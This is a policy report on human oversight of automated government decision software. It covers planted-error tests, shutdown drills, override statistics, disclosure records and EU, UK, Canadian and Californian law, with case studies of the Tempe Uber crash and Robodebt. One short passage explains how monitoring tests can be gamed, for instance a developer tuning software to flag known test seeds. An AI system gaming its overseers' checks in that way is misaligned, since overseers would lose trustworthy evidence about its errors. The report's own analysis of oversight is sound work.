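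Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared seeding with the practice in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Their volunteers, who were not radiologists, searched for letters or for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. In the seeded version, one person read each image instead of two, and seeds filled the time saved. With the more realistic discs, seeding raised both hits and false alarms, and the volunteers did not become clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. Their result is a reason not to replace a second reader with seeds, but it does not show that seeds are useless where there is already only one reader.

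A small rise in false alarms at the agency could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. Raising the catch rate from 68% to 75.6% would correct about eight more errors a year, while raising the false-override rate by a tenth of a percentage point would overturn about 100 correct decisions. An experiment with 32 students could easily miss a rise that small. The agency should recheck a sample of overrides on real claims as well as count the seeds officials catch.

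*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to pass them instead of doing the job. An official who fears dismissal could catch every seed by objecting to every claim. The paper suggests responding to a missed seed with a break, a change of task or retraining, which would give staff less reason to cheat.

### Shutdown drills and a manual fallback

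In a shutdown drill, the director orders a stop and the agency records how long the software keeps making decisions. Staff then check that queued payments have stopped, decide claims by hand for a few hours and restart the software. Without such a drill, the agency may not know whether the shutdown control works on the current version of the software. Proposed tests of AI shutdown systems are meant to address the same problem.

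The fallback largely determines how long the director can keep the software off. Suppose an official needs half an hour to decide a claim by hand. Ten officials working only on claims could decide about 150 a day, while 450 arrive. The backlog would reach 1,500 after a week and 6,000 after four, so the agency would need to decide in advance which claimants could not wait. If the drill showed that officials needed an hour per claim, the backlog would grow by 375 a day instead of 300.

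The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when people have not practised taking over from an automated system. Ice disrupted the aircraft's airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected. According to the EDPS, the pilots lacked adequate training to fly by hand in that situation, and all 228 people on board died. The case supports practising for a sudden handover, but it is only indirect evidence for drills at a benefits office, where staff would have hours or days to adjust.

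A half-day drill would delay about 225 claims and take up the officials' time. Restarting could also cause a fault. The agency could reduce these risks by stopping one function at a time, although it might then miss problems that appear only when everything stops at once. Announcing the date would spare claimants some disruption but would show only how staff perform when they are ready. A sensible compromise might be an announced full stop once a year, with smaller unannounced ones in between.

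Drills may also make the power more credible. A developer who has watched the director stop the software and restart it safely can no longer assume that the agency depends on the software too heavily to switch it off. But the developer may still doubt that she would accept the embarrassment of a real suspension.

### Rotation and unaided practice

Because people lose skills they do not use, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If each official decided one claim a day from scratch, this would take five hours a day across the office, or about two-thirds of a full-time post. The agency could then compare their decisions with the software's to show officials where they were getting out of practice. When the two differ, the software is not necessarily wrong, since an official working by hand may well make more mistakes than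 it does.

The evidence for this practice comes mainly from research on skill loss, which does not establish how much practice is enough. One claim a day may give officials too little experience with rare, complicated cases. The agency could choose those cases deliberately, but then officials would get less practice at the ordinary work they would have to do during a shutdown.

Moving staff between tasks may help with attention and boredom. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetitive work and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and sharing cases gave them some sense of community,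 but they still doubted that their work mattered. The group was small, and the tutors' doubt may have been reasonable, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The agency could address such doubt more directly by telling officials what happened after each fault they reported.

There is also a case for replacing overseers after a fixed term. EDPS describes this proposal by Johann Laux, whose work on "institutionalised distrust" assumes that overseers may be biased or make mistakes. Term limits would make it harder for an overseer to become too close to the organisation she oversees, but they would also remove people just as they had learned the software's typical faults. Rotating tasks within a week avoids that loss but does little to keep overseers independent, so the agency might rotate officials' tasks and reserve term limits for its outside auditor.

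### Deciding before seeing the output

An official who records her own decision before seeing the software's cannot simply agree with it from the start. If she writes "pay", sees "refuse" and changes her answer, reviewers can later establish whether the software corrected or misled her. An ordinary log would show only that she accepted a refusal.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways of making people think before they took an AI's advice. As a group, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants liked the more effective designs less. Sterz and colleagues also conclude that making people think first partly counters the tendency to follow the system's output but makes the system less acceptable to its users.

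Other results suggest that deciding first has limited benefit. Some participants in the West Point study switched to a wrong answer even after giving their own, and making their own assessment did not help physicians notice a faulty diagnostic AI. Deciding first seems to protect people from some individual errors, but there is less reason to expect it to help them notice a pattern across cases.

Deciding all 100,000 claims first would also take officials 50,000 hours a year, at half an hour per claim, which would defeat the purpose of the software. The agency could instead use the method only for decisions that are hard to reverse and a small random sample of ordinary claims. Officials should not know in advance which claims are in the sample, or they may take more care with those.

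### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

Poland's profiling software required counsellors to give a reason only when they changed its result. Privacy International, a campaign group, reported in 2024 that a British Home Office tool for immigration cases did the same. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, extra work led people to accept wrong recommendations, but the requirement alone does not show that officials did so.

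Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer may let a wrong output stand if overriding it means filing a report and she thinks she could not explain herself well. They did not test this, and they note that feeling accountable could also make her more careful. An agency can encourage that care without favoring acceptance by requiring the same explanation whether she overrides an output or lets it stand.

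Asking for no reasons at all would also be equal, but it would hide how officials use their discretion. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges responded to identical risk scores differently depending on race. The judges did not have to give reasons, so the pattern emerged only when researchers later analysed many cases together.

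Written reasons can become a formality. Lumbroso proposes that each important decision should include a condition that would have reversed it, in a form someone else can check. A colleague could not check "I agree with the software", but could check "I accept the refusal because the bank statement shows €9,000 in savings, and would have approved the claim below €6,000" against the statement and the rule. An official could still invent a reason after the fact, but a colleague might now catch a false one.

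If each reason took one minute to write, giving one for every claim would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time post. The agency could save most of that time by asking for reasons on only a random sample of decisions, with acceptances and overrides sampled at the same rate. It would still need to explain refusals to claimants, whoever made the decision.

### Reading an override rate

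An agency that has made overriding easier can use the override rate to check whether officials now do it more often, but can learn little from the rate about whether they do it well. For example, two teams might each oversee 10,000 cases with 100 errors.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 1 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 20 | 99 |
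| Catch rate | 80% | 1% |
| False-override rate | 0.2% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 40 | 198 |

Team A removes more than half of the errors, while Team B nearly doubles them. Team B does no better than chance, since 100 of these cases picked at random would contain one error on average. Both teams would meet a requirement to override at least 1% of decisions.

A high rate of agreement is just as ambiguous, as it was with the Durham police. EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean the officers were uncritical or the software was reliable.

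Rechecking overrides and seeding errors make the rate much more informative. Rechecking Team A's overrides would show that 80 were right. If the team also caught 80% of seeded errors, the agency could estimate how many errors the software had made:

number of errors = right overrides ÷ catch rate = 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100.

This works only if seeds are as hard to notice as real errors. Suppose the software makes 100 real errors, and a team catches 40% of them but 80% of the seeds. The team would correctly override 40 decisions, and the agency, assuming that these were 80% of the real errors, would estimate that there had been only 50. Seeds that are too easy to notice can therefore make both the overseers and the software look better than they are. A random audit independent of the officials would help reveal the mistake.

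*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests watching whether people spend less time on each review while approving the same share, or disagree less as a session goes on. These warning signs are useful because an agency can collect them with almost no effort, but they are weak evidence on their own, since an official may also get faster as she learns the job.

### What a public record should contain

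Outsiders can see this only if the agency publishes it. Laux proposes that organisations disclose how their human oversight works, the results of tests on it, and any AI that helps the overseers. A useful record for a system stop would have six entries.

| Entry | What the benefits agency would publish | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The director's post, and the deputy who acts in her absence | Whether someone can always act |
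| Grounds | The error rate or other event that calls for a stop | Whether she ignored her own threshold |
| Each use | The time, the functions stopped, the reason and the date of restart | How she uses the power in practice |
| Refused requests | Who asked, by role, with the evidence and her reason for refusing | Whether disuse reflects calm or reluctance |
| Test results | Catch and false-override rates, the number of seeds, and the time the last drill took | Whether the power still works |
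| Fallback | How many claims staff can decide by hand, and which come first | How long the agency could manage without the software |

Organisations are probably most likely to leave refused requests out of the record. Without them, outsiders could not tell a quiet year from one in which the director turned down eight officials who wanted her to act. The duty to publish an order to a central bank has the same gap, because it does not cover an order that a minister considered and dropped. Recording refusals would also give the director a reason to take requests seriously, since her decision not to act would become public.

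The agency should publish the record every year, even if nobody used the power. A short statement that the director received no requests and completed two successful drills is much more informative than publishing nothing. Because the director has an interest in looking competent, an outside auditor should compile the test results and let staff report requests missing from the record directly to the auditor.

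### What publicity could spoil

Publishing too much could make the tests easier to cheat. A developer who knew how the agency designed its seeds could adjust the software to flag those errors, and a fraudster who knew which claims officials reviewed could avoid them. The agency can publish how many seeds it used and what share officials caught without describing the seeds. It should always publish the false-override rate alongside the catch rate, so that officials cannot improve the figures by objecting to everything.

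Security requires some secrecy too. An attacker who triggered the stop could delay hundreds of payments a day, so the agency should share the technical details only with those who need them. If the stop fails in a drill, the agency should tell its regulator at once but might wait until it has repaired the fault before telling the public. That delay needs a deadline, or the agency could hide the fault indefinitely.

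Publicity can also make overseers more timid, as it seems to have done with bail judges facing re-election. Publishing officials' names next to their overrides could have a similar effect. With 50 seeds each, a ranking of the ten officials would also largely reflect chance. The public would learn nearly as much from figures for the whole office, which would put less pressure on individual staff.

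The director has a weaker claim to this protection because she holds the greater power and can explain her decisions. She might still hesitate to stop the software if she had to defend herself in public the same day, just as Alistair Darling hesitated when he feared a public row with the Bank of England. The agency could tell claimants about a suspension immediately, because it affects their payments, and publish her full reasons a month later. Applying the same deadline when she refuses requests to stop the software would prevent her from avoiding scrutiny by leaving it on.

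## What does the law ask of the person who can override?

Some legal tests depend on whether a person could have intervened in an automated decision, and others on whether a person actually took part in it. An override that officials rarely use can satisfy the first kind of test but usually not the second. The EU's AI Act mostly uses the first kind, and data protection law uses the second. Common law also requires officials with discretion to stay willing to make exceptions.

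These laws don't require overseers to catch a minimum share of errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the system's decisions, but courts and regulators look mainly at the overseer's authority, knowledge and involvement. An agency could therefore comply even if its officials miss most errors.

### Article 14: what the system must allow

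Article 14 of the AI Act sets rules for how developers ("providers" in the Act) design high-risk AI systems. The benefits agency's software would probably be high-risk, because that category includes AI that controls access to essential public services. If the software only applied rules written by people, the Act would not cover it, though data protection law still would.

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The second requires oversight to aim at preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. The third requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to take, or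 both. For example, it could build a screen that shows which records the software used and tell the agency to recheck a sample of claims each week.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

First, the person who can override the system must understand what it can and cannot do and be able to monitor it for malfunctions. A faulty update is seldom visible in a single claim, so someone at the agency must have figures covering many claims, and the software should make those figures easy to collect.

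The second is to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI just as often after a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At the agency, a developer could explain automation bias in a manual but could not reduce an official's workload of 45 claims a day.

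It is also unclear how anyone would prove a breach. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for judging whether overseers recognise their own automation bias or whether oversight is "effective". Testing officials with deliberately planted errors would provide some evidence, but the Act does not set the share they must catch.

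Third, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the software labels a claim "high risk", the official needs to know whether about half of such claims are fraudulent or only one in fifty.

The fourth ability is the case override, which here includes deciding not to use the system. The agency's officials have this power on paper. The clause does not require them to use it, so a year without overrides would not in itself breach Article 14.

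Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. A stop that let queued payments go out would probably not meet this standard. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow the agency to give this power only to the director, as long as overseeing the software is part of her job.

### Two people for a biometric match

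Article 14's last paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

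Two checks can help a great deal if they are independent. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both would wrongly confirm only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of them. But if the second person usually copies the first, or the same poor photograph misleads both, the figure could be close to 20%. Requiring two confirmations also blocks more true matches. If each person wrongly rejects 5%, together they would block nearly 10%.

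The agency would not need two people to check a claimant who logs in with her face, because the Act treats confirming a claimed identity differently from searching for one person among many.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Poland's job centres probably would not have met this requirement, since counsellors had little training and some managers prohibited overrides. The benefits agency would be more likely to meet it if it trained its officials and told managers not to penalise them for overriding. Whether "support" includes enough time is less certain. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, but an official can hardly use her authority if she has no time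 to open the file.

The article also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the developer or distributor and the authority that supervises such systems, without undue delay. The agency's director might have to suspend the software, even if the queue grew, once an audit showed that an update was wrongly refusing hundreds of people the money they live on.

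A director could otherwise avoid this duty for a time by not looking for problems, so the article also requires deployers to monitor the system. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for the agency, because the record of how the software handled a claim could be gone before an eight-month appeal ended.

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026, shortly before they were due to take effect. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and public services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The delay gives companies more time to understand and apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which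 are still unfinished.

The amending regulation generally exempts systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must bring their older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. If the agency already uses its software and does not significantly change the design, it could wait until then to meet Articles 14 and 26.

### Article 22: did a person take part?

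The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a benefit claim clearly does.

A reserve power over case decisions cannot take most of them outside Article 22. If the agency's officials examine one claim in fifty, nobody takes part in the other 98,000 decisions each year. An official could have changed any of those decisions, but no official considered them, so they are solely automated.

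In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would need legislation, because it has no contract with its claimants and someone who needs money for food can hardly consent freely.

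That legislation must still leave claimants a way to reach a person. Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's point of view and a right to contest the decision only under the contract and consent exceptions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include at least these rights too. The agency's override then serves a different purpose. It lets an official correct the decision when a claimant asks, but the decision is still automated. Article 22 also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records, which would affect claims for disability benefits.

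### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The same case, usually known as SCHUFA, concerned a German credit agency of that name, which calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sold the scores to banks. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

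The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

One of the court's reasons was that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, a rejected applicant could not get a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have no duty to give her one, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

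An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the outcome depended on the factual finding about how banks behaved, so it is unclear how closely a third party must follow a score before the ruling applies. If the benefits agency bought fraud scores from a company and refused 98% of the people with bad scores, the company would probably be making automated decisions itself, even though an official signed every refusal.

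The judgment does not settle whether the result would change if an official thoroughly examined each file and then agreed with the score. The agency would have a stronger argument if it could prove that the official had done so.

### Uber: when a review is only symbolic

WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes how Uber deactivated drivers' accounts after deciding that they had committed fraud, which cost the drivers much of their income. Uber said that people had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court accepted this argument. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found on the facts that these reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, whose member Jacob Turner assisted the drivers' lawyers.

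The ruling gave the drivers less than its reputation might suggest. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found a breach of the right to information under Article 15 of the GDPR for three of the four drivers. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, adds that the court did not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

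BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A signature on every refusal at the benefits agency would therefore prove little. The agency would have better evidence if its records showed that the official had opened the bank statements, asked the claimant about a discrepancy and explained why she agreed with the software. If she spent eight seconds on each claim, a court would probably treat the agency's review much as the Dutch court treated Uber's.

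### Britain, Canada and California

Britain replaced Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

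Existing guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, explains the phrase in more detail. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against all the available information and consider other relevant factors. They need the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. The regulator also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Planting errors for reviewers to catch and requiring written reasons would help the agency show that they did.

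The agency's 98,000 unexamined decisions would also count as solely automated in Britain, but the 2025 Act generally permits such decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The agency could therefore automate most ordinary claims there without a special law, though claims involving health data face stricter conditions.

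Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions when the possible harm is greater. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At the lower two levels, where effects are usually brief or reversible, software may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where effects are lasting and hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

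If the agency's software fell into one of the upper levels, its ten officials would have to decide all 450 claims a day. Even if they did nothing else, they would have about ten minutes for each. Spending half an hour on each claim would require roughly 30 officials. The agency could comply much more cheaply by having its ten officials approve claims quickly, which is the kind of nominal oversight Green criticises.

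California's privacy regulations define human involvement in more detail. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the regulations treat the business as using automated technology in place of a human decision. From January 2027, a business that does this for significant decisions, such as firing someone, must give notice and meet other duties. The regulations apply only to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits agency. If they did, officials who knew the software well but looked only at its score would fail the second condition.

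A California bill would have gone further by barring employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, and legislators took up the subject again in 2026.

### The duty to stay open to exceptions

Under a common-law rule that long predates widespread automated decision-making, an official given discretion by law may follow a policy but must not apply it so rigidly that she refuses to consider exceptions. Lawyers call this mistake "fettering a discretion".

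The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, reported in 1971. The government could give companies grants towards new equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the ministry could have such a policy, even one precise enough to be called a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. British Oxygen lost because officials had considered its argument before refusing.

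The principle is easy to apply to software. Suppose the law lets the benefits agency cancel a debt in cases of hardship, and its software refuses everyone who earns more than €1,500 a month. The threshold is lawful as a policy. A woman who earns €1,600 writes that she pays for her disabled son's care, which the online form did not ask about. If nobody reads her letter, or managers have forbidden staff to depart from the software's answer, the agency has probably fettered its discretion. If an official reads and considers the letter but still refuses, she has no ground for complaint under this rule.

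Officials can therefore lawfully decline to use an override in every case, but they may be acting unlawfully if they are never willing to consider it. An agency that granted no exceptions in 1,000 cases could have complied in every one, although a court might want evidence that officials had considered the arguments. The rule is also less demanding than Article 22, because officials do not have to look for exceptions that nobody has raised.

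It helps only where the official has discretion. If the law says that everyone below a certain income must receive a benefit, the software only has to determine whether the claimant qualifies. A wrong refusal would be unlawful because the agency had misapplied the law, whether or not anyone was willing to consider exceptions.

### Is reviewing every decision the wrong control?

Palmer objects that rules requiring a person to take part in each decision slow systems down and are not the best way to control them. In *The red flag for AI?*, he identifies four common requirements for review: it should happen before the decision takes effect, and the reviewer should have authority, competence and independence from the output. He accepts the last three but thinks they should apply to the oversight system as a whole, which should also give people a clear way to contest a decision and have it corrected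 quickly.

Research on overrides supports much of this. The agency's officials may introduce far more errors than they correct, so a law requiring them to review all 100,000 claims could make the results worse.

The reply based on the affected person's rights is that she bears the harm until a wrong decision is corrected. Palmer quotes a 2025 resolution in which the Global Privacy Assembly, an international group of data protection authorities, said that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after they have felt a decision's effects. An agency's low average error rate does little for a claimant who loses her home while waiting for an appeal. She may also have important information that the software lacks, and she has a claim to be heard even if hearing everyone would not reduce the total number of errors.

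A right to contest a decision also depends on the person noticing that something is wrong. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, argues that individual members of the public should not be responsible for recognising and challenging harmful systems. His proposals for the British government include assessments before a system is used, regular audits and compulsory reporting of incidents. Palmer wants similar measures but starts from different concerns.

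The agency could give claimants a hearing without reviewing every refusal. Suppose the software refuses 10,000 claims a year. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time posts. If the agency instead sent each claimant the proposed refusal with its reasons, and one in ten replied, officials could consider the replies in 500 hours, before anyone lost money. The agency would still need random audits to protect people who did not understand the letter or were too ill to answer it. Their refusals would also remain solely automated, so in the EU the agency would still need a law that allowed them.

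## Who answers when the automated system acts?

Some person or organisation can nearly always answer for an automated decision, but often it should not be the person who could have overridden it. In two well-documented failures, a fatal crash in Arizona and an unlawful debt scheme in Australia, earlier choices by managers and senior officials left the people closest to the system poorly placed to prevent harm.

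### Four meanings of accountability

Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses a claim. Holding someone accountable could mean making them explain the refusal, correct it, compensate the claimant or take the blame. These duties can fall on different people. The developer may be the only one who can explain why the software misread a document, but only the agency can pay the benefit. The agency may also owe the claimant the interest on a loan she took out to cover her rent, even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

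Blame is the hardest of the four to assign, because it requires someone who behaved badly and could have done otherwise. An agency that finds nobody to blame may still have to explain the decision, correct it and pay compensation.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. If it then causes harm, neither had enough control to deserve the blame, and there is nobody else to blame.

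The argument does not rule out compensation, since the law often makes people pay for harm they could not have predicted. An employer, for example, usually pays when an employee drives carelessly on the job. The argument also has a weakness when applied to blame, because a company that puts an unpredictable machine on the road knows the machine will make mistakes and chooses what precautions to take, even though it cannot foresee each mistake. The gap is therefore widest when nobody could have anticipated even the kind of failure that occurred.

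The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the reverse problem, in which someone with little control gets too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues add that blaming the overseer can keep a faulty system in use.

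### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal liability, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video.

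According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, which left hard braking to the operator. She had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Phone records showed that the operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

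The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. The agency also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

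Uber had removed several protections, including the second operator in each car and, whenever its software was driving, Volvo's own emergency braking. In simulations, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved, and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so they had reason to know distraction was a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator, who had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

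Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

The crash does not fit Matthias's responsibility gap well. Nobody at Uber could have predicted how the software would classify Herzberg that night, but the company knew that its experimental software would sometimes fail, and people there decided how much protection would be in place when it did.

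Elish's idea fits better, though Vasquez had more control than the typical person in a moral crumple zone. She had working brakes and a clear view, and Uber had trained her to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. But the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to counter. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove one driver's carelessness than to connect a death to many decisions within a company. Uber paid compensation and later restored both the second operator and Volvo's braking, but only Vasquez was held criminally responsible.

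### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control of a system. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

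One obvious reason in Tempe was to avoid hitting people, wherever they crossed. The car failed the tracking condition because it detected Herzberg but did not slow down for her, even with a person at the wheel. Software that slowed down whenever it could not identify an object ahead would have satisfied the condition better, without any human intervention.

The tracing condition is harder to judge. Uber may seem to have met it, because Vasquez had learned about the software's limitations and knew that she had to watch the road. On a stricter reading, Uber needed a manager who understood the risk that operators would lose attention and accepted responsibility for it. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and did not adequately recognise that risk.

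People may also disagree about which reasons the system should track. Uber had limited emergency braking partly to prevent erratic stops, which can also endanger people. Even if we agree that both Vasquez and a manager should answer for the crash, the two conditions do not determine how to divide the blame between them.

### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so anyone who examined the method could have predicted its errors. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly figures. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software divided a person's yearly pay by 26 and compared this average with what they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, inferred that the person had under-reported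 their income and demanded repayment unless they could prove otherwise.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total. She then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, the second half of the Australian tax year, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The software would assign her A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100, which simplifies the real rules, she would appear to owe

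13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850.

She would actually owe nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer if someone's pay is steady. Before Robodebt, staff used it fairly rarely, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In 2014 Human Services found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, but the department had good reason to doubt the method before the scheme began.

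The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government unlawfully recovered more than A$750 million from more than 380,000 people.

### What staff could change

Staff could correct a debt if the person sent payslips or other evidence, but they could not change the rule that applied the average when no evidence arrived. Staff had previously made more checks with employers before sending notices, but under Robodebt people had to find the records themselves, sometimes for work as long ago as 2010.

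Staff who recognised the fault could report it, but reporting it achieved little. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the fault with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded. In an account published by Riotact (2023), another former employee said managers had told staff "in very strong terms" not to raise their concerns.

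Budget targets made the problem worse. Karen Harfield, who managed compliance at Human Services, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required more interventions (The New Daily, 2022). Such a target rewards managers for opening more cases, whether or not the debts are real.

The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to deal with practical problems that recipients had experienced, but left averaging in place. In April, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. A system stop protects people only if someone finds and fixes the underlying fault before restarting the system.

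### Whom the Royal Commission held responsible

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, attributed the scheme mainly to senior people. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. Early in 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, removed references to averaging and the need for new legislation from a draft brief for the minister. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March said the method for calculating overpayments would not change.

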